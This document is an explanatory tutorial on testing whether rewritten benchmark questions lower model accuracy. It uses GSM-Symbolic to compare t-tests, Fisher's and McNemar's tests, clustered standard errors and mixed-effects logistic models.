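# Testing whether a benchmark's variants change model accuracy: mixed-effects logistic models, odds ratios and Holm-Bonferroni correction

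## Original questions, variants and the data they produce

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. They put each question to the model, mark the answer correct or incorrect, and report the share of correct answers as the model's accuracy. Some researchers then rewrite the questions with new names, numbers or wording and compare the model's accuracy on the two sets. A lower score on the rewritten set may mean that the model knew the particular questions and lacked the skill they test, but researchers need statistics to judge whether the difference supports that or any other conclusion.

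*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on 100 grade-school maths problems from a public benchmark and on 5,000 rewritten versions of them. The model answered 88.0% of the originals and 82.1% of the rewritten versions correctly. The accuracy difference, meaning accuracy on the rewritten questions minus accuracy on the originals, is −5.9 percentage points. But 100 problems is a small sample, and there would have been no drop if the model had missed six more of the originals. For most purposes, the drop is real if it would recur with another 100 problems of the same kind.

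An *item* is one question that a model answers, with the answer marked correct or incorrect. An *original* is an unchanged question from the existing benchmark, and a *variant* is a changed version of an original, meant to test the same skill. An original and all its variants form a *template*. The *variant effect* is the change in a model's chance of answering correctly when variants replace originals.

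### Why researchers write variants

The usual reason for making variants is leakage. Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the web, which can include a public benchmark and its answers. A model that has seen the test may then score well without being able to do the task. GSM8K, the benchmark behind the Phi-3.5-mini figures, is a likely candidate for leakage because it is a popular public set. It has more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) give leakage as the motive for GSM-Symbolic. Changing the numbers in a question changes its answer, so a model can't rely on one it has memorised.

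Another way to avoid the problem is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Variants also test robustness, which is whether accuracy holds under changes that should make no difference. GSM8K has a family of such tests, several of which appear in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which reuses the 100 problems of GSM-Symbolic. GSM-IC inserts irrelevant sentences. R-GSM changes the order in which a problem states its facts, and accuracy fell by more than 30% on the models its creators tested. GSM-Plus applies eight types of change.

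### The design of GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 problems at random from the 1,319 in GSM8K's test set and turned each into a template with blanks. The conference version of their paper (Mirzadeh et al., 2025) shows one original problem beside its template. In the original, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a new tube of bouncy balls for her nephew, which makes 62 toys in total. The task is to find how many balls came in the tube, which is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

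The pattern replaces Sophie's name, the relative and every number with a blank. A program fills the blanks at random, drawing the counts of blocks, animals and rings from the range 5 to 100, so that the parts add up to the total. For example, with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 30 rings and a total of 200 toys, the same steps as before give the answer 105.

The team generated 50 variants from each pattern, 5,000 in all, and checked ten per pattern by hand. They also rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

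They then ran 25 models. Twenty-one were open-weight models (anyone can download them) with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview. Every prompt began with the same eight worked examples, each a problem with a step-by-step solution, and ended with the item being tested. The models answered by greedy decoding, in which the software takes the most probable next piece of text at each step, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time. The two o1 models were exceptions because OpenAI's interface did not let users control how the next piece of text was chosen.

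### The headline claim

Each pattern has 50 variants, so the 5,000 items split into 50 sets of 100, with one variant of every problem in each set. A model gets one score per set, and Mirzadeh and colleagues reported the mean of these 50 scores and their standard deviation, which measures how far a single score typically lies from the mean. Phi-3.5-mini had a mean of 82.1 and a standard deviation of 3.38, and its worst and best sets were around 15 points apart. Its score on the original questions, 88.0, is 5.9 / 3.38 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations above the variant mean.

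Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote that the score on the originals was often more than one standard deviation from the variant mean, and was above that mean for 21 of the 25 models. A recount from their results table gives 20 models whose original score is more than one standard deviation above the variant mean. Mistral-7B-v0.3 falls just short of that threshold, with 44.0 on the originals and 40.0 ± 4.43 on the variants. GPT-4o scored almost the same on both (95.0 on the originals and 94.9 on the variants), and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did slightly better on the variants (74.6) than on the originals (74.0).

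GSM-Symbolic offered leakage as one explanation for the drop in accuracy. Its broader hypothesis was that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. This hypothesis was also based on results from harder variants with extra clauses, and other researchers have disputed it.

Some rows of the published table are probably copies of others, because different models hardly ever have the same mean and standard deviation to the decimal. Gemma2-9b and Gemma2-9b-it, a base model and the version of it that Google trained further to follow instructions, both have 87.0 on originals and 79.1 ± 2.99 on variants. Two more such pairs also have identical entries. Gemma-7b and Gemma-7b-it have the same variant score, 25.6 ± 3.25, although they scored 50.0 and 33.0 on the originals. When Długosz and colleagues ran Gemma-7b themselves,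 it scored 48.0 on originals and 47.7 on variants, a drop of 0.3 points compared with 24.4 in the published table. Their scores for Phi-3.5-mini, 87.0 and 79.4, were much closer to the published ones.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Długosz and colleagues also used the old models because they wanted to reproduce the study. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) was a re-run that included two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It dealt mainly with a separate part of the original study, in which the variants contain an irrelevant clause, and concluded that the 2024 findings no longer describe the strongest models. The GSM-Symbolic numbers are still useful for learning how to test a variant effect, but they are a poor guide to what AI can do at the end of 2026.

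### One row per answer

Such an experiment produces one row of data for every answer, and accuracy percentages discard most of that detail. Długosz and colleagues give an original question and its 50 variants the same template number, code the original as 0 and the variants as 1, and record whether each answer was correct. *GSM-Symbolic* reports only accuracies over whole sets, so the entries in the last column below are invented to show the layout.

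| Model | Template | Variant (0 = original, 1 = variant) | Correct (1 = yes, 0 = no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| … | … | … | … |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| … | … | … | … |

Statisticians call this long format, and analysis software usually takes it as input. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces one example, the open-source package evalstats.

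Each template contributes 51 rows, one for the original and 50 for its variants, so each model has 5,100 rows, of which only 100 are originals. One answer changes accuracy by 1 percentage point on the originals but by only 0.02 points on the variants. Most of the uncertainty about the gap between the two accuracies therefore comes from the originals, and adding more variants per template does little to reduce it.

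Rows from the same template also have correlated outcomes. A model that misreads how Sophie's toys add up will probably get many of the 50 variants of that problem wrong, while a model that understands the story will get nearly all of them right. Five thousand variants of 100 problems therefore provide less information than 5,000 unrelated problems would.

### Null hypothesis, p-value and confidence interval

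The *null hypothesis* is that there is no effect. For variants, this means a model has the same chance of answering correctly on originals as on variants. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, ICLR Blogposts, 2025) uses this null hypothesis in its re-analysis of GSM-Symbolic. For Phi-3.5-mini, it would mean a chance of about 82.1% on both, with the higher score of 88 correct originals due to luck.

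A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose Phi-3.5-mini has an 82.1% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. According to the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of correct answers, about 15 in 100 sets of 100 problems would then give a score at least 5.9 points above or below 82.1. The p-value is therefore 0.15. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this one is not. The 0.15 is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and it is a rough figure because the calculation treats all problems as equally hard.

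A *confidence interval* is a range of plausible values for an unknown quantity. A 95% method produces intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives an interval from 80.2% to 93.0% (again a calculation). The variant accuracy of 82.1% is inside this interval, near the lower end.

### Odds and log-odds

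The *odds* of a correct answer are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, p/(1 − p). Phi-3.5-mini's odds were 0.88/0.12 ≈ 7.3 on originals, or about seven right answers for each wrong one, and 0.821/0.179 ≈ 4.6 on variants.

The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 when the chance is 50%, positive above that and negative below. Unlike a percentage, they have no upper or lower limit. Phi-3.5-mini's log-odds fell by 0.47, from 1.99 on originals to 1.52 on variants.

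The choice of scale affects which drops look large. Phi-2, an older Microsoft model, fell from 53.0% to 41.4% in the published table. That is 11.6 points, about twice the 5.9-point drop of Phi-3.5-mini. In log-odds, both models fell by 0.47, with Phi-2 going from 0.12 to −0.35. A drop of 5.9 points is a big change for Phi-3.5-mini because it started at 88% and had few wrong answers, so its errors grew by half, from 12 per hundred to nearly 18.

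### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

An accuracy figure can estimate two different quantities, and its uncertainty depends on which one it estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) formally distinguishes them. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. *Generalized accuracy* is performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark.

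With greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-mini's benchmark accuracy on the 100 originals is 88%. Repeating the run with the same model and prompts should give the same answers, apart from small technical differences. If only these 100 originals and 5,000 variants mattered, the 5.9-point drop would need no statistical test.

Scores on the 100 problems are uncertain estimates of accuracy on the larger population the problems represent. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov describe sampling a template from the pool of possible problems, then sampling names and numbers to fill it. A different sample of templates would give different scores. Phi-3.5-mini scored 84.9% on the full GSM8K test set, so the 100 sampled problems happened to be a little easier for it than the rest. That alone does not explain the drop, because easy originals tend to have easy variants, but it shows roughly how much a score can depend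 on which 100 problems are chosen. The p-value and confidence interval calculated above both concern generalized accuracy.

Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider than those for benchmark accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same can happen when comparing originals with variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion about how language models reason goes well beyond the 100 problems they used, so their argument depends on a drop in generalized accuracy.

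## Simple tests of a drop in accuracy, and where they fail

Phi-3.5-mini's 5.9-point drop is evidence about grade-school problems in general only if chance would rarely produce a gap that large. Chance can affect which 100 problems were chosen, which names and numbers appear in each original, and which ones the program drew for each variant. A significance test compares the gap with its *standard error*, the typical size of its chance fluctuations, so the result depends on which of these sources of variation the standard error covers. Simple tests of the same two accuracies, 88.0% and 82.1%, give p-values from less than one in a trillion to 0.15.

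### The one-sample t-test

A one-sample t-test compares the mean of several measurements with a fixed number. Mirzadeh and colleagues used it in an appendix to the conference version of their paper. The measurements were a model's 50 scores on the variant sets, and the fixed number was its score on the originals. The standard error of a mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of measurements, which for Phi-3.5-mini is 3.38/√50 ≈ 0.48 points. The test statistic is

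t = (82.1 − 88.0) / 0.48 ≈ −12.3

With 50 measurements, any t beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level, and a t of 12 has a p-value far below one in a trillion. The appendix reports significant differences for "an overwhelming majority of models", with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as the exceptions. Applying the same formula to all 25 rows of the results table gives 23 significant differences, of which 21 are drops.

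A t-test assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, and Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that theirs roughly did. But the formula has no term for chance variation in the score on the original questions. It treats 88.0 as the model's exact accuracy on questions of that kind, although the score is 88 correct answers out of only 100.

The test gives a significant result whenever the original score is more than 2.01 × 0.48 ≈ 0.96 points from 82.1. Scores on 100 questions are whole numbers, so only 82 and 83 would not be significant. Suppose there is no variant effect and the originals behave like one more variant set, with a mean of 82.1 and a standard deviation of 3.38. They would score 82 or 83 less than a quarter of the time, so the test would report a nonexistent difference about three times in four, instead of the intended 5% of the time. The same problem would appear if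 we treated one of the 50 variant sets as the originals and tested the others against it.

More variants make the problem worse. With 5,000 variant sets instead of 50, and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be about −123, even though the extra sets add no information about the originals.

### Fisher's exact test

Fisher's exact test compares two proportions and allows for chance in both. Ivanova and colleagues used it in their re-analysis because the published table gives only accuracies, from which they could recover the counts. For Phi-3.5-mini the counts are:

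| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Variants | 4,105 | 895 | 5,000 |

Of the 5,100 answers, 4,193 are correct. If originals were no easier than variants, the 100 originals would be like a random draw of 100 answers from all 5,100, and on average about 82 of them would be correct. The probability of drawing 88 or more correct answers is 7.7%. A two-sided test also counts results in the other direction that are at least as unlikely, here 76 or fewer, which have a probability of 6.9%. The p-value is the sum of the two probabilities, about 0.15. The model would have needed 90 correct originals for the drop to be significant.

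Ivanova and colleagues show their p-values only in a chart, so the 0.15 is a calculation from the published accuracies, but it agrees with their finding that Phi-3.5-mini's drop is not significant. Of the 25 models, four differ significantly between originals and variants at the 5% level. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 do worse on variants, and Llama3-8b does better. (They also tested groups of models together and found weak evidence of a general drop.)

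Two of these four results probably come from the copied rows in the published table. Llama3-8b, a base model, has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version, 74.6 ± 2.94, just as Gemma-7b shares one with Gemma-7b-it. When Długosz and colleagues ran the base models again, neither result came back:

| Model | Originals → variants, published | Originals → variants, rerun |
|---|---|---|
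| Gemma-7b | 50.0 → 25.6 | 48.0 → 47.7 |
| Llama3-8b | 61.0 → 74.6 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 → 30.5 | 36.0 → 27.5 |
| Phi-2 | 53.0 → 41.4 | 60.0 → 39.7 |

Llama3-8b's 14-point gain turns into a drop of 8 points.

Długosz and colleagues think their results most likely differ from the published ones because the model files on Hugging Face have changed since 2024. They also mention small differences in prompt formatting. A copying mistake would explain these particular rows better. In the published table, five base models each have the same variant score as their instruction-tuned versions. In the rerun, all five instruction-tuned models scored within 5 points of their pair's shared score, while four of the five base models missed it by 18 points or more. Someone appears to have entered the instruction-tuned models' variant scores in the base models' rows. If so, the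 two "significant" results compare one model's accuracy on originals with another model's accuracy on variants. Gemma-7b's row is also odd because its score is higher on a harder set of variants with an extra clause (26.0) than on the ordinary ones (25.6).

Of the two remaining models, Phi-2 again has a significant drop by Fisher's test on the rerun figures, by a wide margin. The smaller drop for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 is not significant at the 5% level.

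Fisher's test fixes the main fault of the t-test, but it assumes that all 5,100 answers are independent. Ivanova and colleagues say in their appendix that the answers are not independent, because questions share templates. They would have preferred a model that gave each template its own probability of a correct answer, but they had no results for individual questions.

### McNemar's test

When the same problem appears on both sides of a comparison, the natural unit of analysis is the pair of answers. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, gives the example of 36 patients who each had a CT scan and an MRI scan. It rejects Fisher's test because that test doesn't account for the pairing, and recommends McNemar's test (1947) instead.

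Suppose Phi-3.5-mini answers the 100 original questions and one variant of each. The totals below are close to its published accuracies, but the four inner counts are invented because the published table does not show which questions the model got right.

| | Variant correct | Variant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original correct | 78 | 10 | 88 |
| Original wrong | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

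The 78 problems that the model solved in both versions and the 8 that it missed in both give no information about which version is harder. McNemar's test uses only the 14 problems on which the answers disagree. If variants were no harder than originals, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, and a 10–4 split would be unremarkable. The usual formula squares the difference and divides by the sum:

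χ² = (10 − 4)² / (10 + 4) ≈ 2.57

This gives a p-value of 0.11, but the formula is a rough approximation when there are few disagreements. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles*, which uses the test to compare two classifiers, switches to exact coin-toss probabilities when there are fewer than 20 disagreements. The exact test gives 0.18 here. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact test too cautious and recommend a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split and gives 0.12.

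Fisher's test on the same totals, 88 and 82 out of 100, gives a p-value of about 0.32. Pairing helps because the model tends to get the same problems right in both versions. If its answers to the two versions were unrelated, it would get about 26 problems right in only one version, split 16 to 10. The p-value would then be 0.24, and the six-problem gap could easily be noise.

GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each original, but McNemar's test takes pairs. Pairing each variant with its original would make 5,000 pairs. In the proportions of the table above, 500 pairs would favour the original and 200 the variant, and χ² would rise from 2.57 to 129. The result would be overwhelmingly significant, as it was with the t-test, and for much the same reason. Each original's answer appears in 50 pairs, so one lucky answer counts 50 times.

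Another option is to use a single variant of each problem. The pairs are then independent, but this discards 98% of the variants and makes the result depend on which set the researcher picks. Phi-3.5-mini's scores varied so much between sets that some would show a large drop and others almost none.

Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when one patient supplies several pairs of answers. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* compared patients' answers to many questions with those of their relatives. It warns that the ordinary McNemar test would underestimate the standard error, and it uses an adjusted test by Durkalski and colleagues. In the terms of GSM-Symbolic, that test first finds one number for each template, Dₜ, which is the model's accuracy on the template's variants minus its result on the original (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). If the model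 solved an original and 40 of its 50 variants, Dₜ would be 0.8 − 1 = −0.2. The statistic is then

χ² = (Σₜ Dₜ)² / Σₜ Dₜ²

where Σₜ means a sum over all 100 templates. Fifty variants now improve the accuracy of one number, and the sample size stays at 100.

### Clustered and paired standard errors

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reaches a similar result from a different starting point. It treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an imaginary, unlimited supply of similar questions. Some benchmarks draw their questions in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. The usual standard error assumes that every question is drawn separately, so it is too small when the model tends to get questions in the same cluster right or wrong together. A clustered standard error adds a term for every pair of questions within a cluster, which is positive when the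 model does unusually well, or unusually badly, on both. If the answers within each cluster are unrelated, these terms cancel and the standard error stays the same. If they always agree, each cluster counts as one question.

Miller tested this on Anthropic models with three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
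| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP and RACE-H are reading tests. On DROP, the usual formula made the score look three times as precise as it was. Of the three, MGSM is the most similar to GSM-Symbolic, because each of its clusters is one maths problem in ten languages.

For comparisons, Miller combines clustering with pairing. The formula was meant for two models that answer the same questions, but it also works for one model that answers originals and variants. Let dₜᵢ be the result on variant i of template t (1 or 0) minus the result on that template's original, and let D be the mean of all n = 5,000 of these differences, which is the accuracy difference. Then

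SE = (1/n) × √( Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ (dₜᵢ − D)(dₜⱼ − D) )

where the sums over i and j cover every combination of two variants from the same template. When every template has 50 variants, this simplifies to

SE = (1/100) × √( Σₜ (Dₜ − D)² )

So a researcher can compute one difference per template and run an ordinary paired test on the 100 differences. Dividing D by this standard error and squaring gives (Σₜ Dₜ)² / Σₜ (Dₜ − D)². This is the adjusted McNemar statistic, except that the deviations in the denominator are taken from the mean difference instead of from zero.

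The standard deviation of Phi-3.5-mini's set scores contains some of the same information as the 100 differences, which the GSM-Symbolic table does not include. If every template had the same 82.1% chance of a correct answer, the scores of the 50 sets would have a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179) ≈ 3.83, but the published figure is 3.38. Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the scores vary less than independent answers would, and suggested that the shared templates were the reason. A problem that the model always solves, or always misses, adds no variation between sets. The gap between 3.38 and 3.83 implies that accuracy varies across templates with a standard deviation of roughly 18 percentage points.

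Accounting for clustering raises the standard error of the 82.1% accuracy on the variants alone from 0.54 points to about 1.9. The 5,000 variants therefore give about as much information about accuracy on problems of this kind as 420 unrelated questions would.

The accuracy difference is another matter. A hard problem is usually hard in both versions, so its difficulty drops out when a researcher subtracts one result from the other. If each original behaves like one more variant of its own template, the standard error of the difference is 3.38 × √(1 + 1/50) ≈ 3.41 points. The calculations so far compare as follows:

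| Calculation for Phi-3.5-mini | Standard error (points) | Drop ÷ standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sample t-test, originals exact | 0.48 | 12.3 | below 0.000000000001 |
| Two-sample z-test, all answers independent | 3.86 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| Paired within templates | 3.41 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

The z-test in the second row is similar to Fisher's test but relies on the normal distribution. Both ignore the templates, which makes them too cautious here because part of the variation they allow for comes from differences in difficulty between problems, and pairing removes those differences.

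The effect is bigger in the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, where Phi-3.5-mini scored 87.0 on originals and 79.4 ± 2.43 on variants. Fisher's test on those figures gives a p-value of 0.08. The paired calculation gives a standard error of 2.45 points and a p-value of about 0.003, so the drop is significant at the 0.05 level only with the paired calculation.

The paired calculation's 0.003 is probably too low, because it assumes that each original is exactly as hard for the model as its own variants. Some originals could be easier than their variants and others harder, with no difference on average. The gap would then vary more from one sample of problems to another than the calculation allows. Długosz and colleagues, who had every individual answer, repeatedly resampled whole templates and got 0.013.

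Miller's method also relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent results is roughly normal. Miller considers this safe for benchmarks with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it for sets of fewer than a few hundred questions, because benchmarks are often small and their questions correlated. GSM-Symbolic, with 100 templates, is in that range. The approximation is weakest for the best models because they miss so few originals. GPT-4o missed only five, so at most five templates could pair a wrong answer on the original with a correct one on the variant.

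For such a model, Dₜ is close to zero on most problems, so the result depends on the few others. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that simple bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also do poorly. It recommends Bayesian intervals or classical methods better suited to small samples.

### The ideal reasoner

Mirzadeh and colleagues answer their critics in Appendix B of the conference version, where they object to treating an answer as a coin toss with a fixed chance of success. They argue that someone who really understands a question will always get it right, even when the names change. Their example is a pupil who can do grade-school maths but not high-school maths. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil scores 10 out of 20 every time. A coin-toss model with a 50% success rate also predicts an average of 10, but with a variance of 5, which Mirzadeh and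 colleagues consider meaningless.

They therefore look at the conditional probability of a correct answer to a variant, given the result on its original. For variants that change only the names, an ideal reasoner would solve 100% of them if it had solved the original and none if it had missed it. Gemma2-9b did not match this ideal, and they report a similar pattern in other models. They accept that the ideal is extreme, since people also make slips, but expect slips to be very rare in sums this simple.

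Much of this is sound. The model's answers are not independent coin tosses, and pairing each variant with its original is the right way to organise the data. Inconsistency is also a finding in itself. An ideal reasoner who scored 88 on the originals would score 88 on every variant set, while Phi-3.5-mini's scores on the variant sets differ by up to 15 points. This shows, without a significance test, that the model falls short of the ideal on these 100 problems, although some of its errors may be arithmetical.

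But conditional accuracy alone can't distinguish inconsistency from a drop in accuracy. Suppose a model has no variant effect, and its accuracy averages 82.1% with the standard deviation of 18 points between templates estimated above. Easy templates are slightly over-represented among the originals it solves, so its expected accuracy on their variants is 0.821 + 0.18²/0.821 ≈ 86%. It would therefore miss about 14% of the variants of problems it had already solved. On average, it would also solve the variants of equally many problems it had missed, so its overall accuracy wouldn't drop. Evidence for a drop has to come from an imbalance between these two kinds of change, which is what McNemar's test measures.

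The pupil example also leaves out the random choice of questions. The pupil's score never varies because the test always has ten questions of each kind. If a teacher drew 20 questions at random from a large pool split evenly between grade-school and high-school questions, the pupil would still average 10, but the score would vary from test to test with a variance of 5. That variation comes from the draw, since the pupil's ability is fixed. Ivanova and colleagues treat chance in the same way.

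The t-test of Mirzadeh and colleagues correctly shows that Phi-3.5-mini's average over all possible variants of GSM-Symbolic's 100 templates differs from the 88 it scored on the original problems. But that 88 includes any luck the model had with the particular names and numbers in the originals, and the test accounts for such luck only in the variants. The test also has no term for the choice of problems, although the 100 problems were themselves a random draw and the paper's wider claims depend on generalized accuracy.

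Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results would not be statistically significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, and that they should have stated their own assumptions more clearly. They write that readers can decide which assumptions are better.

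## The mixed-effects logistic model

Because Długosz and colleagues ran 20 of the language models themselves, they could give each template its own probability of a correct answer, as Ivanova and colleagues had wanted to do. For each language model they fitted a *mixed-effects logistic model*, a logistic regression with fixed and random effects. A fixed effect, such as the average variant effect, is the same for every template. A random effect differs from template to template, and the regression treats its values as draws from a distribution. Statisticians often call this a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM).

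### Logistic regression without templates

A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of a correct answer from features of the item. If the only feature is whether the item is a variant, the equation is

log( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + β₁x

where p is the probability of a correct answer, and x is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The intercept β₀ is the log-odds on originals, and β₁ is the change in log-odds from originals to variants. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, Phi-3.5-mini got 87.0% of originals and 79.4% of variants right, so β₀ = 1.90 and β₁ = 1.35 − 1.90 = −0.55.

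This only restates the two accuracies on another scale. The standard error of β₁ still assumes that all 5,100 answers are independent, which was the weakness of Fisher's test.

### A random intercept for each template

The next version adds a term for the difficulty of each template:

log( pₜᵢ / (1 − pₜᵢ) ) = β₀ + β₁xₜᵢ + uₜ, with uₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

- pₜᵢ is the probability that the language model answers item i of template t correctly.
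- xₜᵢ is 0 if that item is the original and 1 if it is a variant.
- β₀ is the log-odds on the original of a typical template, meaning one with uₜ = 0.
- β₁ is the variant effect in log-odds, which this equation assumes is the same for every template.
- uₜ is the random intercept of template t. A positive value means that the template is easier than a typical one.
- σ is the standard deviation of the random intercepts. The symbol ~ means "is a draw from".

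Software for mixed models uses a shorthand for this equation:

`Correct ~ Variant + (1 | Template)`

The outcome is to the left of the tilde and the fixed effect to the right. The 1 stands for an intercept, and the vertical bar means "for each". The software adds β₀ automatically.

For Phi-3.5-mini, Długosz and colleagues report σ = 2.91 and an odds ratio (e^β₁) of 0.33, so β₁ = ln 0.33 ≈ −1.1. With these two values, an intercept of about 3.8 reproduces the overall accuracies of 87% and 79%. The equation then gives these chances of a correct answer (all calculated):

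| Template | uₜ | Original | Each variant | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (one standard deviation below typical) | −2.9 | 71% | 45% | 26 |
| Typical | 0 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 4 |
| Easy (one standard deviation above typical) | +2.9 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 |

The change of −1.1 in log-odds lowers accuracy by 26 points on a hard template and by almost nothing on an easy one. It is twice the −0.55 from the plain regression because −1.1 is the change within a single template, while −0.55 is the change in the log-odds of overall accuracy.

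### Fitting the model

The software looks for the values of β₀, β₁ and σ that make the recorded answers most probable. That probability, as a function of the three values, is the *likelihood*. If we knew uₜ, the likelihood of one template's answers would be a simple product, with pₜᵢ for each correct answer and 1 − pₜᵢ for each wrong one. Since uₜ is unknown, the software averages the product over every value uₜ could have, weighted by how probable that value is:

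Lₜ = ∫ [ Πᵢ pₜᵢ^yₜᵢ (1 − pₜᵢ)^(1 − yₜᵢ) ] φ(u) du

Here yₜᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, Πᵢ is the product over the template's 51 items, and φ is the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Each pₜᵢ depends on u through the equation above. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the 100 template likelihoods.

This integral has no exact formula, so the software approximates it. Długosz and colleagues used lme4, a package for the statistical language R, whose default method is the *Laplace approximation*. For each template, lme4 finds the value of u at which the integrand is highest, measures its curvature there, and replaces the integrand with a bell curve of the same height and curvature. The area under the bell curve, which is its height times √(2π) times its standard deviation, approximates the integral.

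Suppose Phi-3.5-mini solves a template's original and 40 of its 50 variants. The integrand peaks at u ≈ −1.3 and is close to a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.35, so the Laplace approximation is very accurate. If the model solves all 51 items, the integrand has a long tail to the right, because any sufficiently easy template would produce the same answers. The Laplace approximation then gives a likelihood of 0.283, while careful numerical integration gives 0.289.

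*Adaptive quadrature* is more accurate than the Laplace approximation. It evaluates the integrand at several points around the peak, spaced according to the width of the bell curve, and takes a weighted sum of the results. With a single point, the two methods are the same. lme4 allows up to 25 points when each group has only one random effect. Extra points make little difference when a template has 51 answers, but they matter much more when it has only one original and one variant, because two yes-or-no answers give little information about u and the integrand can be far from a bell curve.

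Bayesian fitting is another option. It gives σ and the β coefficients prior distributions, then draws samples of their plausible values. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models, fitted its accuracy models with lme4 and also fitted a Bayesian version for every result that showed no difference.

### What 50 variants contribute

Within a template, uₜ affects the original and the variants equally. Subtracting one log-odds from the other leaves

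(β₀ + β₁ + uₜ) − (β₀ + uₜ) = β₁

so a template's difficulty drops out, as it does in the paired calculation.

The 50 variants mainly show how hard the template is. If Phi-3.5-mini solves 40 of them, its chance of solving the original should be about 80% if there is no variant effect, and about 92% if β₁ is −1.1. Its single answer to the original then slightly favors one of these two possibilities. The 100 templates therefore give 100 pieces of evidence about the variant effect, many of them weak.

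σ determines how far answers from the same template count as repeats. If σ were 0, the equation would reduce to plain logistic regression, with 5,100 independent answers. Statisticians often express σ as an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in log-odds that lies between groups:

σ² / (σ² + π²/3)

The π²/3 ≈ 3.29 is the variance of the chance element in a logistic model. For Phi-3.5-mini, the intraclass correlation is 8.49 / 11.78 ≈ 72%. Across the 20 language models, σ ranges from 2.24 to 4.17, which gives intraclass correlations of 60% to 84%. The spread of Phi-3.5-mini's set scores in the rerun also suggests a high correlation. The calculation that equated the published 5,000 variants with 420 unrelated questions equates the rerun's 5,000 with only about 155.

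### From words to maths problems

The idea of treating test questions as random draws comes from the study of language. In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Benito-Santos, Ghajari and Fresno (2025), in *Robust Estimation of Population-Level Effects in Repeated-Measures NLP Experimental Designs*, retell his example. Two researchers test the same hypothesis, each with a different sample of 20 words, and get significant results that contradict each other because each treats 20 words as if they were the whole language. Mirzadeh and colleagues' t-test has the same flaw, with 100 maths problems in place of the words.

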